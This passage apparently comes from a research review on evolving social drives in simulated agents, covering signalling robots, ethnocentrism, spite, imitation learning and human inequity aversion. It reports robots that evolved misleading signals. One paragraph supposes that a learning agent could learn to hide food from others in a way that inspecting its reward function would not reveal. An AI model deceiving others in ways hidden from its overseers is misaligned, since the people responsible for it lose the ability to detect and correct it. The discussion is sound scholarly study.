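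Mitri and colleagues also tested whether a high mutation rate was keeping the light informative. Halfway through the experiment they cut the rate to a hundredth of its original value, and robots then shone near food 8 per cent of the time instead of 12. But the light was as informative as before, because the robots foraged better and more of them gathered at the food.

A robot can hide information by keeping its light off or mislead others by turning it on in the wrong place. *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, 2007) compared groups of ten clones with groups of ten unrelated robots, selecting either the best individuals or the best groups of each kind. In three of these four arrangements, robots evolved useful signals and found more food than robots with disabled lights. Among clones selected as groups, robots in 12 populations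 signalled near food and those in the other eight near poison. Signalling near food worked better, but no population switched to it in the last 200 generations, since changing either the signal or the response alone would have ruined the communication.

Deception evolved only among unrelated robots selected as individuals. These robots tended to light up when far from food, and in 17 of 20 populations other robots still approached the light. These groups found less food than groups without lights. Floreano and colleagues suggest that the attraction to light evolved early, when robots lit up at random and the light still marked the food, and that robots then evolved to exploit it by lighting up elsewhere. The robots had no beliefs or intentions, so "deception" here means only that a signal evolved because it drew rivals away from food.

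Either close kinship or selection of whole groups was enough to prevent this. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, later varied kinship more finely and found that the light became a better guide to food as relatedness rose from 0 to 1. Among unrelated robots, the light was a worse guide than in a control experiment with robots that could not see blue light and so gained nothing by hiding food. Selection had therefore removed information that the light would otherwise have given.

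How often robots signalled was a poor measure of their honesty, because populations of clones found more food the more they signalled, while populations of unrelated robots found less. *Conflict of interest and signal interference lead to the breakdown* reports a similar result from an experiment with bacteria, in which chemical signalling declined as relatedness fell.

### Favouring one's own group

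In 2006 Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod published a model in which agents evolve to favour their own group without memory or reputation. Agents live on a grid of 50 by 50 squares whose opposite edges join, and each carries one of four visible markers. It inherits one instruction for neighbours with its own marker and another for everyone else, which gives four possible strategies. Their average shares at the end of 2,000 rounds were:

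| Strategy | Helps own group | Helps other groups | Share of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ethnocentric | yes | no | 75% |
| humanitarian | yes | yes | 15% |
| selfish | no | no | 8% |
| traitorous | no | yes | 2% |

In each round, an agent starts with a 12 per cent chance of reproducing. Helping a neighbour lowers this chance by one percentage point and raises the neighbour's by three. Offspring settle on an empty square next to their parent, and every agent has a 10 per cent chance of dying.

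For roughly the first 300 rounds, humanitarian agents compete closely with ethnocentric ones, because groups grow in separate patches and few agents meet outsiders. Once the grid fills up, ethnocentric agents receive help from other groups and give none back. Later tests with only some of the strategies showed that this harms the population as a whole. A population of humanitarians alone grew to about 1,707 agents, compared with 1,615 for ethnocentric agents and 659 for selfish ones. But when humanitarian and ethnocentric agents shared a grid, the ethnocentric agents outnumbered the humanitarians by 1,369 to 257.

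Critics argue that the model is really about kinship. Because offspring settle next to their parents, about three quarters of meetings are between relatives. A neighbour with the same marker is a relative 89 per cent of the time, and a relative has the same marker 95 per cent of the time. The marker therefore works as an easy test of kinship, and ethnocentric agents do well because they mostly refuse to help non-relatives.

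Removing parts of the model supports this reading. Without markers, about 80 per cent of agents on the grid evolve to help. Without the grid, when agents with markers meet at random four times a round, about 86 per cent help nobody and 10 per cent are ethnocentric. *The Geography of Ethnocentrism* (Bausch, 2015) also reports more cooperation when the model has no groups. Favouritism also declines when markers become a less reliable sign of descent. If 30 per cent of offspring get a different marker from their parent, humanitarians overtake ethnocentric agents.

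Unlike in Peter Taylor's model, competition between neighbours probably doesn't cancel the benefit of helping here, because many squares are empty and patches of helpers can grow denser. The effect also depends on small neighbourhoods. Ethnocentric agents do only as well as selfish ones once each agent has 16 neighbours, so the model is a poor guide to favouritism in a nation or a large tribe.

### Altruism that depends on war

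In 2007, Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles proposed another way altruism could evolve, in groups larger than a family. In their model, each agent is either altruistic or not towards its own group, and either tolerant of or hostile to other groups. Altruists give something up to benefit their group, and hostile agents miss out on the gains from peaceful exchange with outsiders. When two groups fight, only agents that are both altruistic and hostile do the fighting. The group with more of these fighters tends to win, and the winners' descendants replace some of the losers.

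Altruism and hostility to other groups each put the individual at a disadvantage. Neither could spread on its own under the conditions that Choi and Bowles considered typical of early humans, but they could spread together because hostility led to wars that altruistic fighters helped their group win. Most of the time, the simulated populations either had many altruistic fighters and frequent wars, or were peaceful and made up mostly of tolerant agents that were not altruistic.

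In this model, the same condition removes both hostility and kindness, so it is the strongest support for the idea that kindness and cruelty evolve together. Its relevance to humans depends on how often ancestral groups fought and how many people died in the fighting, which archaeologists dispute.

### Harming others at a cost to oneself

In the fishing example, visible spite benefited the agent because its partner backed off. Biologists usually define spite more strictly, as harm to another that also lowers the agent's own fitness. Such behaviour can still spread if it hurts rivals more than it hurts the agent.

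Suppose that four agents compete only with each other for places in the next generation. Each spiteful agent pays 2 to take 8 away from another agent chosen at random. No agent attacks itself, so every peaceful agent faces one more attacker than a spiteful agent does, and loses an extra 8/3, or about 2.67, on average. This is more than the cost of 2, so spite spreads. Among ten agents, the extra loss is only 8/9 and spite dies out. In general, paying c to do harm h spreads among N agents if

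h/(N − 1) > c

This is Hamilton's rule with relatedness −1/(N − 1) and a negative benefit. The way an outer loop ranks agents can create or remove this condition. If it forms hundreds of random groups of four and picks the winner within each group, selection favours spite. If it ranks all the agents together, harming three groupmates hardly changes an agent's rank, and selection acts against spite because of the agent's own loss of 2. By the same formula, the fine in Harvest, which takes 1 point from the agent that imposes it and 50 from its target, could spread as pure spite in any population of up to 50 agents. Wang and colleagues trained 50 agents, and at that size the advantage would be only 0.02 points per fine.

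Relatedness can also be negative in large populations if agents direct harm at those unlike themselves. In red fire ants, workers kill queens that lack a particular gene, so the victims carry it less often than the average ant.

In 2014 Patrick Forber and Rory Smead studied the evolution of fairness in a small version of the money-sharing game in which a responder can refuse an offer. Refusing an offer of 2 out of 10 costs the responder 2 and the proposer 8. Fair play evolved more often when agents met others with a different strategy more often than they would by chance. But spite evolved too, as some agents both made unfair offers and refused them. An agent that refuses an unfair offer may therefore have evolved to hurt rivals rather than to defend fairness.

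### Programs that copy themselves

Simulations of self-replicating programs have no built-in rule for reproduction. *Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026) starts with 16,384 programs, each made of 32 random bytes of machine code. In each round, every program receives 24 units of energy and shares its memory with a partner. Every instruction uses one unit, and the program with more energy runs faster. A program can reproduce only by writing its own code over its partner's. It can also steal energy, but it loses a fifth of what it takes.

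A program always ends an encounter with more energy if it steals, so each pair faces a prisoner's dilemma. Programs that copied themselves emerged from the random bytes, and stealing stayed rare, although one would expect thieves to take over when partners are random and programs have no memory.

Jha and colleagues used a simpler model to look for the reason and found that the outcome depends on the order of events. When agents interacted first and the richer one then copied itself, thieves took over. When the agents' energy before the encounter determined which one would copy itself, stealing could not affect that choice, and cooperators took over. Cooperators also took over when copying came first, because a thief then stole from its own copy. In this case, assortment was complete even though partners met at random, so the result agrees with Hamilton's rule. When the order could also evolve,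 cooperators took over as long as mutual stealing did not increase the total energy.

It is less clear what limits stealing among the programs themselves. Jha and colleagues argue that greedy thieves run out of shared energy before they can finish copying. But when they varied the size of each theft, the share of thieves did not fall steadily as thefts grew. It was 31 per cent at 16 units, 7.5 per cent at 24 and 30 per cent at 64. The "cooperation" that evolved was also only restraint about wasting energy, since a program that never steals still reproduces by erasing its partner's code.

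### Selection among learned strategies

Altruism can also spread when agents that share no genes copy one another. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* (2025) notes that when robots pass learned behaviour to one another, they can come to lower their own chances of survival to help robots with which they share information. The shared behaviour then has the same role as a shared gene.

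Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes applied cultural selection to language models in 2024. Twelve agents running the same model each wrote a strategy in words and then played a game in which a recipient gets twice what the donor gives. Donors could see how the recipient had treated others. After each generation, the richer half survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Over ten generations, populations running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more generous, while those running OpenAI's GPT-4o did not.

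The rules of selection were the same for both models, so the difference must come from what the models proposed and how they used their predecessors' advice. The models in the 2024 experiment are now old, and newer ones may rank differently. In 2025 Richard Willis and colleagues had language models write complete strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and let the strategies compete. Whether aggressive or cooperative strategies did better depended on which model had written them. In both experiments, the models' training text may have shaped the outcome as much as selection did, and the same is true when language models write reward functions.

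### Whether kindness brings the vices with it

A search rich enough to produce kindness can also produce deception, but whether deception evolves depends on who is related to whom and how the outer loop chooses parents. In Floreano and colleagues' experiments with signalling robots, every population had the same network, arena and lights, so each could have evolved either honest or deceptive signals. Clones evolved useful signals, while unrelated robots selected as individuals evolved misleading ones.

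Ranking agents across many groups can discourage spite without preventing altruism from evolving. Waibel and colleagues selected among all 1,600 of their robots, and altruism still evolved when relatedness was high enough. However, the robots could not harm one another, so the experiment did not test whether spite would have appeared.

Favouritism is harder to separate from altruism. If helpers do well because they tend to meet other helpers, an agent that can recognise likely helpers does even better by refusing to help anyone else. Waibel and colleagues' robots avoided favouritism only because they could not tell one another apart. An experimenter who wants parents to care for their own young cannot rely on this, because the parents need some way to recognise their young and can use the same information to neglect a neighbour's.

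A search over reward functions might also miss deception of the kind seen in these simulations. The robots could not learn, so they had to inherit the habit of keeping their lights off near food. A learning agent rewarded only for eating could discover within its own life that light attracts competitors, and start hiding its food. Inspecting its reward function would not reveal the deception, because it would contain no drive to deceive.

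## Searches for drives to imitate and learn from others

Mitri and colleagues' robots evolved to approach blue light because other robots' lights marked the food. They inherited this habit of using others as a source of information, but an agent that learns could acquire it during its lifetime if following others led to food. Ordinary rewards such as food might therefore be enough for agents to learn copying, but evolution could also build in a tendency to watch others, a reward for doing what they do, or a rule for choosing whom to copy. A reward for doing what others do would be an innate drive in the sense used so far, whereas a tendency to watch them could instead be built into the senses or the learning rule.

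### Movements, goals and results

A young ape that watches its mother crack a nut with a stone could learn from her in several ways:

- In imitation, it copies her movements. It lifts a stone with the same grip and strikes the nut as she did.
- In copying of goals, it tries to get the nut open but may do so its own way, for example by throwing it against a rock.
- In learning from results, it notices that nuts from that tree contain food and later goes there, without moving as she did or sharing her aim.

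Strict imitation is difficult because the observer has to turn the sight of another's movement into commands to its own muscles. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, call this the correspondence problem. Researchers who work with simulated agents usually use "imitation" more loosely, to mean copying another agent's choice of action or its route.

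### Why copying can spread without raising average fitness

In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that copying can spread through a population and leave it no better off. An invented example shows why. A behaviour that suits the current world earns an agent 10 points. An agent can always find it by trial and error, but loses 4 points doing so and ends up with 6. A copier loses no points and adopts the behaviour of a random member of the previous generation. Between generations, there is a 0.2 probability that the world changes and all the old behaviours stop working.

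Let p be the share of agents that learn for themselves and q the chance that a copier's behaviour works. The copier needs the world to have stayed the same, and it needs a model whose behaviour worked. The model was either an independent learner or a lucky copier, so over the long run

q = 0.8 · [p + (1 − p)q]

which gives q = 0.8p/(0.2 + 0.8p). The copier's average fitness is 10q:

| Share of copiers | Independent learner | Copier |
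|---|---|---|
| almost none | 6 | 8 |
| 62.5% | 6 | 6 |
| 90% | 6 | 2.9 |

Copiers do better while they are rare, so they spread. As they do, fewer agents find out what works now, and copying becomes less reliable. The spread stops when copiers make up 62.5 per cent of the population. Copiers and non-copiers then both have an average fitness of 6, the same as if nobody copied. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) also describes how social learning can be self-limiting when innovation puts the innovator at a disadvantage. An outer loop that compared only the average fitness of populations with and without copiers would score them equally here, even though selection among individuals had favoured copying.

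*Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* recounts that theorists first saw copiers as parasites on information that others had worked to acquire, and later found conditions under which copying helps the whole population. One way it can help is through critical copying, in which every agent first tries a copied behaviour and learns for itself only if that fails, so that everyone ends up with a behaviour that works. Copying succeeds 80 per cent of the time and yields a fitness of 10, while learning for oneself yields 6, so average fitness rises to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2, provided that testing a behaviour does not reduce fitness. Van Leeuwen and Call (2016) note in *Conservatism and “copy-if-better” in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* that social learning needs guidance to be adaptive.

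### A tournament of learning strategies

To find out which guidance works, Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2011), in *How copying affects the amount, evenness and persistence of cultural knowledge*, and an earlier paper used a computer tournament. Entrants submitted strategies for agents in a world with 100 possible behaviours, whose payoffs differed and sometimes changed. In each round, an agent could do one of these things:

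- try out a new behaviour at random and learn its payoff
- observe what another agent was doing and roughly how well it paid
- perform a behaviour it already knew and collect the payoff

Agents died at random, and those that had earned more were more likely to have offspring, which inherited their strategy.

*Why Copy Others?* (2010) reports that strategies relying heavily on copying did remarkably well in a competition, even when learning alone carried no greater penalty. Most theory had predicted that a mixture of copying and independent learning would win. The winner, discountmachine, learned almost entirely from others and took into account how old its information was.

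Copying was useful because agents usually performed the best behaviour they knew, which unintentionally filtered the information available to others. For example, an agent that knows behaviours worth 1, 4 and 10 will perform the one worth 10, so an observer sees only that one. Picking among the three at random would give the observer 5 on average. The example based on Rogers's argument lacks this filter because each agent has only one behaviour to copy.

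The age of information matters because payoffs change. If each payoff changes with probability 0.05 per round, a payoff seen ten rounds ago is still correct with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6. If the average payoff is 3, a behaviour that was worth 10 ten rounds ago now has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 3 = 7.2. An agent that also knows a behaviour that was worth 8 last round should perform that one instead.

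The tournament supports an inherited rule for when to copy and how much to trust old information. It provides little evidence about drives, because people wrote the strategies and the agents did not learn from reward. It also does not describe how people behave. *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* reports that people in laboratory tests of such models copy less than would be best for them.

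### Imitation that evolved in the learning rule

Borenstein and Ruppin (2005), in *The evolution of imitation and mirror neurons in adaptive agents*, evolved the ability to imitate instead of building it in. Borenstein (2006) describes the experiment in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Adaptive Populations*. The world is in one of four states, and each state has one correct action out of four. The correct actions are reassigned at random at the start of each agent's life, so no agent can inherit them. A demonstrator always performs the correct action. The agent sees the state on 60 per cent of steps and the demonstrator on 20 per cent. It should act only when it sees the state, and its fitness depends on how closely its output matches the correct action over the last 400 of its 500 steps.

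The agent receives no reward during its life. Its neural network changes by Hebbian learning, in which a connection grows or shrinks according to the activity of the two units it joins. For each connection, the genes set the starting strength, the sign, the learning rate and one of five learning rules. The simplest rule that changes anything is

Δw = (1 − w) · oⱼ · oᵢ

where w is the strength of the connection and oⱼ and oᵢ are the activities of the two units.

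A simplified case shows how this can produce imitation. Seeing the demonstrator's action activates a unit that also triggers the same action in the agent. If the agent also sees the state at that moment, the connection from the state to this unit grows. With a starting strength of 0.2, a learning rate of 0.5 and both units fully active, the connection grows to 0.6, then 0.8, then 0.9. Seeing the state alone is then enough to trigger the action. If the agent sees the state and the demonstrator independently, it sees both on about 12 of its first 100 steps, or three times per state.

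After about 2,000 generations, the best agents regularly performed the correct actions, having seen only a few demonstrations. When Borenstein changed the correct actions halfway through an agent's life, successful agents learned the new ones. About half of the evolutionary runs succeeded, while the others converged early to poorer solutions.

Many of the successful networks contained units that were active both when the agent performed a particular action and when it saw the demonstrator perform it. Neuroscientists have found cells with this property, called mirror neurons, in monkeys' brains. As in the boxes world, evolution could build in what never changed, which here was the match between the picture of an action and the action itself. The agents still had to learn which action suited each state.

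In a commentary, *The evolutionary link between mirror neurons and imitation*, Borenstein and Ruppin question Michael Arbib's proposal that the mirror system existed before imitation. Their simulated agents show that the two can evolve together. *From Imitation to Action Understanding* also reports units with mirror properties in simulated agents that evolved to imitate. Some psychologists think instead that mirror neurons form by ordinary associative learning, for instance when an infant watches its own hand move. Borenstein and Ruppin's agents could not perceive their own actions, so they could not learn to match seen actions with performed ones in this way. The simulation may therefore exaggerate how much of this matching has to be innate.

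It also left out several problems that animals face. The agent received the demonstrator's image through separate inputs, so it didn't have to look for the demonstrator or tell it apart from the scenery. There was only one demonstrator and it was never wrong, so the agent didn't have to choose whom to copy.

In another experiment in the same work, Borenstein built in imitation to test how it affects evolution. Foraging agents chose teachers from their own generation, preferring fitter ones, and copied what the teachers did just before finding food. Their offspring inherited none of this learning, yet the population evolved better innate foraging than one without imitation. Agents could copy only a teacher's innate behaviour. If they could also copy what others had learned, the whole population might come to behave alike, and selection could no longer favour good genes over bad ones. A strong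 drive to copy could thus let other, faulty drives persist.

### When ordinary reward is enough

In *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020) asked whether agents that learn only from their own reward would learn to use cues from experts' behavior. The agents moved on a small grid with three identical-looking goal tiles, and nothing marked the order in which to visit them. An agent gained 1 for the first goal tile it reached and 1 for each later tile it visited in the right order, and lost 1.5 for each wrong one. A first guess between the two remaining tiles therefore lost 0.25 on average, but an agent could work out the order from the result. In most experiments, two experts shared the grid with the learner. All agents turned from red to blue as they gained reward and back to red after a mistake, so success was visible.

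Agents that trained alone stopped after the first tile in every run. So did ordinary learners that trained alongside experts. Ndousse and colleagues trace this to the learning rule, which changes the policy's parameters θ in proportion to

Σₜ Rₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The second factor is the direction that makes action aₜ more likely in state sₜ, and Rₜ is the reward that followed. If an agent watches an expert unlock a door but earns no reward itself in that attempt, every Rₜ is zero, so the sum is zero and the agent learns nothing from watching the expert.

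The researchers then also trained the network to predict the agent's next view from its current view and action. Predicting this well requires the network to represent what the experts are about to do, and the network improves at it whether or not the agent earns any reward. Most learners trained this way came to outperform the experts, though some runs failed completely. The successful learners waited while an expert tried the tiles and incurred the penalties, then followed the expert. Agents with the same prediction task but no experts still failed.

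The prediction task does not reward the agent for copying, so an agent that gains little from following another can learn to stop. When Ndousse and colleagues removed the penalty for wrong tiles, agents had no incentive to learn from experts and came to rely on their own exploration. When experts were always present, agents came to depend on them and did worse alone. Switching to a mixture of 75 per cent solo episodes and 25 per cent episodes shared with experts preserved the agents' ability both to learn from experts and to act alone. Ndousse and colleagues never removed the colour signals, so the experiment can't show whether agents need to see who is succeeding.

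Other agents have learned from others without the extra task. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues note that reinforcement learners readily learn to follow a better-informed agent through a maze. Ndousse and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Diana Borsa and others in which learning beside an expert helped only if the expert knew something hidden from the learner. Ordinary reward can be enough when following brings an early gain.

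### What an agent needs to remember a demonstration

Bhoopchand and colleagues moved the task into a simulated three-dimensional landscape and required more of their agents, which had to watch an expert, remember the order of the goals after the expert left, and do this in new worlds without further training. With n goals, the chance of picking a rewarded order at random is 2/(n − 1)!, which is 1 in 3 for four goals and 1 in 12 for five.

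They measured transmission by comparing the agent's scores when the expert stayed throughout (A_full), left halfway (A_half) or never came (A_solo), with E as the expert's own score:

CT = ½ · (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ · (A_half − A_solo)/E

If an expert scores 20, an agent that can only follow it scores 20, 10 and 0 in the three cases, so its CT is 0.75. If the agent also remembers what the expert did, it scores 20, 20 and 0, and its CT is 1. An agent that solves the task by itself scores 20 in every case, but its CT is 0 because it gained nothing from the expert.

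The researchers trained the network to predict where the other player was, which made it attend to that player. They also made the expert appear and disappear during training, and widened the range of worlds as the agent improved. They then removed one ingredient at a time:

| Removed | Result |
|---|---|
| memory | no score and no transmission |
| expert | no score and no transmission; agents avoided the goals |
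| task of locating the other player | no score and no transmission; agents treated the expert as background |
| the expert's absences | weaker transmission; agents followed but did not remember |
| gradual widening of worlds | much weaker transmission in complex worlds |

The reward did not include a term for copying. In a small, simple world, agents first learned to follow the expert, then to remember its route, and later to test the goals for themselves. They then scored more than the expert and mostly stopped copying it, so their CT fell back towards zero. Agents that had trained without an expert never reached this stage. Copying was a step towards independence here, so a permanent reward for matching the expert might have held the agents back.

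Agents with all the ingredients copied very faithfully. Each order of goals also worked in reverse, but in 1,000 trials the agents always went round in the direction they had seen. When the expert showed a wrong route, they copied that too, and kept repeating it after the expert had gone, despite the penalties. Bhoopchand and colleagues attribute this to the training, in which the experts had been nearly perfect. They add that their tests do not show whether an agent remembers the path it walked or the order of the goals, so "imitation" may cover different skills even within one experiment.

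### A reward for influencing others

In 2019 Natasha Jaques and colleagues gave agents a reward for changing what other agents do. Although the researchers designed this reward by hand, it shows what a social drive concerned with information can look like. The agent asks how likely its partner was to take each action b, given the agent's own action a. It then compares this with the average over all the actions a′ that it might have taken instead:

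influence = D[ p(b | a) ‖ Σ p(b | a′) π(a′) ]

Here π(a′) is the probability that the agent takes action a′, and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For example, a partner might go left with probability 0.9 when the agent moves and 0.1 when the agent stands still. If the agent moves half of the time, the partner goes left with an average probability of 0.5, and moving earns the agent an influence reward of 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If the partner ignores the agent, the reward is zero.

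With this reward, groups collected more in Cleanup and Harvest. One agent in Cleanup learned to move only when it was going after apples, so its movement signaled to the others that apples were available. But the formula does not require influence to be helpful, so an agent could also earn the reward by getting in its partner's way. The reward is closer to a drive for attention or approval than to a drive to copy, because it goes to the agent being watched rather than the one watching.

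### Attention, matching and the choice of whom to copy

The case for built-in attention is the strongest, since Bhoopchand and colleagues' agents learned nothing from experts without it. The researchers point out that human infants show a similar bias from a very young age. But they supplied the agents' bias themselves, using the other player's true position during training, and they concede that a simpler world or a better learner might make it unnecessary. Evolution could also lead agents to learn from experts by more general means, since Ndousse and colleagues' agents did so when trained to predict everything in view.

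A rule for whom to copy is clearly useful, but experience can supply at least part of it. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* distinguishes copying anyone at random from copying the majority or the most successful. Schultner, Molleman and Lindström (2025), in *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, tested whether people learn such rules from reward. In their model, a person estimates the value of an option as

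Q = s₁w₁ + s₂w₂

where s₁ is a feature of the option itself, such as the size of a rabbit to hunt, and s₂ is a social feature, such as the share of other people hunting rabbits. After each outcome, the person adjusts both weights by the same rule. If following others has paid off, w₂ becomes positive and the person will follow majorities in new situations too. If it has gone badly, w₂ becomes negative.

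In an experiment with 285 people, the majority's choice was the better one for some participants and the worse one for the others. When they all then faced two new options, 92 per cent of the first group followed the majority on their first choice, but only 30 per cent of the second group did. Results were similar in another experiment that showed other people's earnings instead of their choices. The first group was further from an even split than the second, and the model allows for people who favour the majority from the start. Adults could have been born with such a preference or acquired it through years of experience, so the experiment can't rule out an innate starting point that learning then adjusts.

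A reward for matching others has the weakest support. Borenstein and Ruppin's agents imitated without any reward, and Ndousse's and Bhoopchand's imitated with a reward for reaching goals. None of these experiments let an outer loop set a reward for watching or matching others, so they can't show whether selection would favour one. Such a reward could plausibly help the ordinary learners that gained nothing from experts on Ndousse and colleagues' grid, because it would give them something to learn from before their first success.

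An experimenter could test this by letting the reward depend on whether another agent is in view, whether the learner has just done the same as that agent, and how successful that agent looks. The worlds would have to include experts that make mistakes. If the learner gets a bonus of m for each match and a penalty of 1 for each wrong goal, following a mistaken expert gives it a net reward of m − 1 per goal, so it gains from repeating the mistake whenever m is above 1. A search that used only perfect experts would not select against such values of m.

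## How the discovered rewards compare with human social drives

Suppose an outer loop produced a reward for matching other agents. We could conclude that the search had reproduced the human drive to conform and that the result explained why people have it only if the evolved reward closely resembled the human drive and we had some reason to think that similar selection produced both.

### Three levels of match

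An evolved reward can match a human drive at three levels:

- Behaviour: the agent does what a person would do in the same situation.
- Inputs: the reward depends on the same things, such as how much a partner has or whether an infant is crying.
- Shape and sign: the reward rises and falls where the person's feeling does, and changes direction at the same point.

An invented example shows how two reward functions can produce the same choices in some situations and different choices in others. Write x for an agent's own payoff and y for its partner's. Agent A's reward is x + ⅔y. Agent B's reward is 0.6x + 0.4y when it has more than its partner, and 1.5x − 0.5y when it has less. As long as both agents stay ahead of their partners, they make the same choices, because B's reward is exactly 0.6 times A's. But if the partner is ahead and the agent can give it another apple without losing anything,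 A does so and B refuses. An experiment that tested the agents only when they were ahead would miss this difference.

Further tests can rule out some reward functions but cannot identify a single one, because different reward functions can produce identical behaviour in every situation. For example, multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding potential-based bonuses leaves the best policy unchanged.

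### Inequity aversion

Agent B's reward follows the model of inequity aversion that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999, which Hughes and colleagues adapted for Cleanup and Harvest. For two people it reads:

U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

U is how much a person values the outcome, and α and β are the weights on envy and guilt, as before. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022) explain in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* that the original model assumed envy is at least as strong as guilt. It also kept β below 1, because a person with a β above 1 would throw away money just to reduce their lead.

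*Distribution*, a page on behavioural economics, describes the same preferences as a weight on the other person's payoff. The weight is β for someone who is ahead and −α for someone who is behind, so an inequity-averse person welcomes a poorer partner's gains and resents a richer partner's.

The ultimatum game shows how the formula works. One person proposes how to divide 10 euros, and neither gets anything if the responder refuses. With α = 0.467, the average that Nunnari and Pozzi found across many experiments, an offer of 2 euros leaves the responder 6 behind the proposer, so accepting is worth 2 − 0.467 × 6 = −0.80. The responder refuses, because refusing is worth 0. An offer of 3 is worth 3 − 0.467 × 4 = 1.13, so the responder accepts. The lowest acceptable offer is about 2.41 euros.

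The guilt weight, β, does not affect this decision, so a spiteful responder with the same α but a negative β would refuse the same offers. Experimenters can measure guilt with a dictator game, in which the recipient must accept whatever the giver offers. Each euro given away costs the giver one euro and reduces their lead by two, so the formula predicts that people with β below 0.5 keep everything and people with β above 0.5 share equally. In practice, many people give an amount in between.

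Later work has challenged the model in other ways. Nunnari and Pozzi combined 289 estimates of the two weights from 40 articles. The averages were 0.467 for envy and 0.331 for guilt, both clearly above zero. Fehr and Schmidt's original assumptions imply averages of 0.85 and about 0.32, so they had set envy much too high. About 40 per cent of the envy estimates were zero or negative, and envy outweighed guilt in only about 40 per cent of the cases with estimates of both. Estimates of envy were higher, and those of guilt lower, when people played against each other than when they made decisions alone.

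In *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011) had the same people play four games. Inequity aversion predicted the behaviour of the whole group but predicted individuals' behaviour less well. The economists Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked also criticised the model, and Fehr and Schmidt (2009) replied in *On Inequity Aversion*.

The formula also leaves out some things that matter to people. In 2003 Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher varied what a proposer could have offered instead. About 44 per cent of responders refused an offer of 2 out of 10 when the alternative was an equal split, but only about 9 per cent refused it when the alternative was to offer nothing. The payoffs were the same either way, so a formula based on payoffs alone can't explain the difference. Fehr and Charness (2025), in *Social Preferences*, review evidence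 that merit and luck also affect how people want to divide things. They conclude that a large majority of people have some kind of social preference, which is a safer claim than saying that any particular formula describes it.

### Other human social drives

*Social value orientation* is the general weight a person gives to other people's outcomes. One common questionnaire offers three choices, which psychologists call prosocial (480 points each), individualistic (540 for oneself and 280 for the other person) and competitive (480 for oneself and 80 for the other). With the average guilt weight of 0.331, the prosocial choice is worth 480 and the individualistic choice only 540 − 0.331 × 260 = 454. Someone who makes the competitive choice gives up 60 points to be further ahead, and this fits the formula only if the guilt weight is negative.

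*Compassion* is a response to another person's distress. In 1981 Daniel Batson and colleagues had students watch another student who appeared to be receiving electric shocks. Those who felt more empathy often offered to take her place even when they could have stopped watching, which would have been enough if they had only wanted to end their own discomfort.

*The wish to be liked* responds to what others think. Keise Izuma and colleagues reported in 2008 that favourable opinions from strangers activated some of the same reward-related brain areas as winning money. Fehr and Charness also discuss whether people are generous to look good to others or to themselves.

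*Jealousy* concerns a relationship that someone else might take over. In 2002 Sybil Hart and Heather Carrington reported that six-month-old infants showed more distress when their mothers paid attention to a lifelike doll than to a book.

*Schadenfreude* is pleasure at another's misfortune. Hidehiko Takahashi and colleagues reported in 2009 that a brain area involved in reward was more active when people read about the misfortunes of a character they had envied.

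*Parental attachment* begins with a response to infant features. In 2009 Melanie Glocker and colleagues altered photographs of babies and found that larger eyes and rounder faces made women without children more willing to care for the babies. These features also increased activity in a brain area related to reward.

Activity in these brain areas can't show that a drive is innate, because learned rewards activate them too. The jealousy seen in six-month-old infants is better evidence, though by that age they could have learned that a mother's attention brings food and comfort.

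### Which of these drives a search has produced

| Human drive | What the searches did | Closest match so far |
|---|---|---|
| inequity aversion | designers supplied the formula and searched for its two weights | cooperative behaviour; designers supplied the inputs and shape |
| social value orientation | evolution put a positive weight on others' points | sign of the weight; designers supplied the inputs |
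| compassion | no search used another's distress as an input | some helping behaviour in robots without reward functions |
| wish to be liked | not tried; designers supplied a reward for influencing others | none |
| jealousy | not tried | none |
| schadenfreude | not tried; harmful acts evolved in agents without reward functions | some behaviour |
| parental attachment | not tried with young that depend on care | none |

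The table covers the searches described so far. It provides little evidence either way about most human social drives, because none of these searches could have produced them.

Of the human social drives, general concern for others best matches the discovered rewards. In Cleanup, the network that Wang and colleagues evolved rewarded agents for other players' points whether those players were ahead or behind. An inequity-averse person would resent a richer partner's gains, so the network is closer to the prosocial orientation. In Harvest, two opposed units could reverse the sign of the reward, but at a certain group total instead of at the point where players were equal.

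The hand-designed version of inequity aversion also differs from the human one in the relative strength of envy and guilt. Hughes and colleagues' best weights were 5 for envy and 0.05 for guilt, a ratio of 100 to 1, compared with about 1.4 to 1 for the human averages. Their weights apply to running totals in a game, so the sizes aren't directly comparable, but there is no evidence that the search found the balance typical of people.

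Kong and colleagues call the rule behind their agents' gifts a model of empathy, but it rewards only partners that have been friendly. The students Batson studied, by contrast, helped someone who had done nothing for them.

### Comparison and habituation

The nearest case of a search explaining a human feeling concerns dissatisfaction. People get used to good fortune and judge what they have against what they hoped for. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked whether an optimal reward function would include these tendencies, although they make people less happy. Their agents learned by Q-learning from the reward

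f = w₁ · r + w₂ · [r − Q(s, a)] + w₃ · (r − ρ)

Here r is the reward from the task, which also serves as fitness. The second term represents habituation by subtracting Q(s, a), the value the agent already expects from taking action a in state s. The third represents comparison with a fixed aspiration level, ρ. Dubey and colleagues varied each weight from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which gives 1,330 combinations, excluding the one where all three weights are zero. They also searched for the best aspiration level, learning rate and amount of random exploration.

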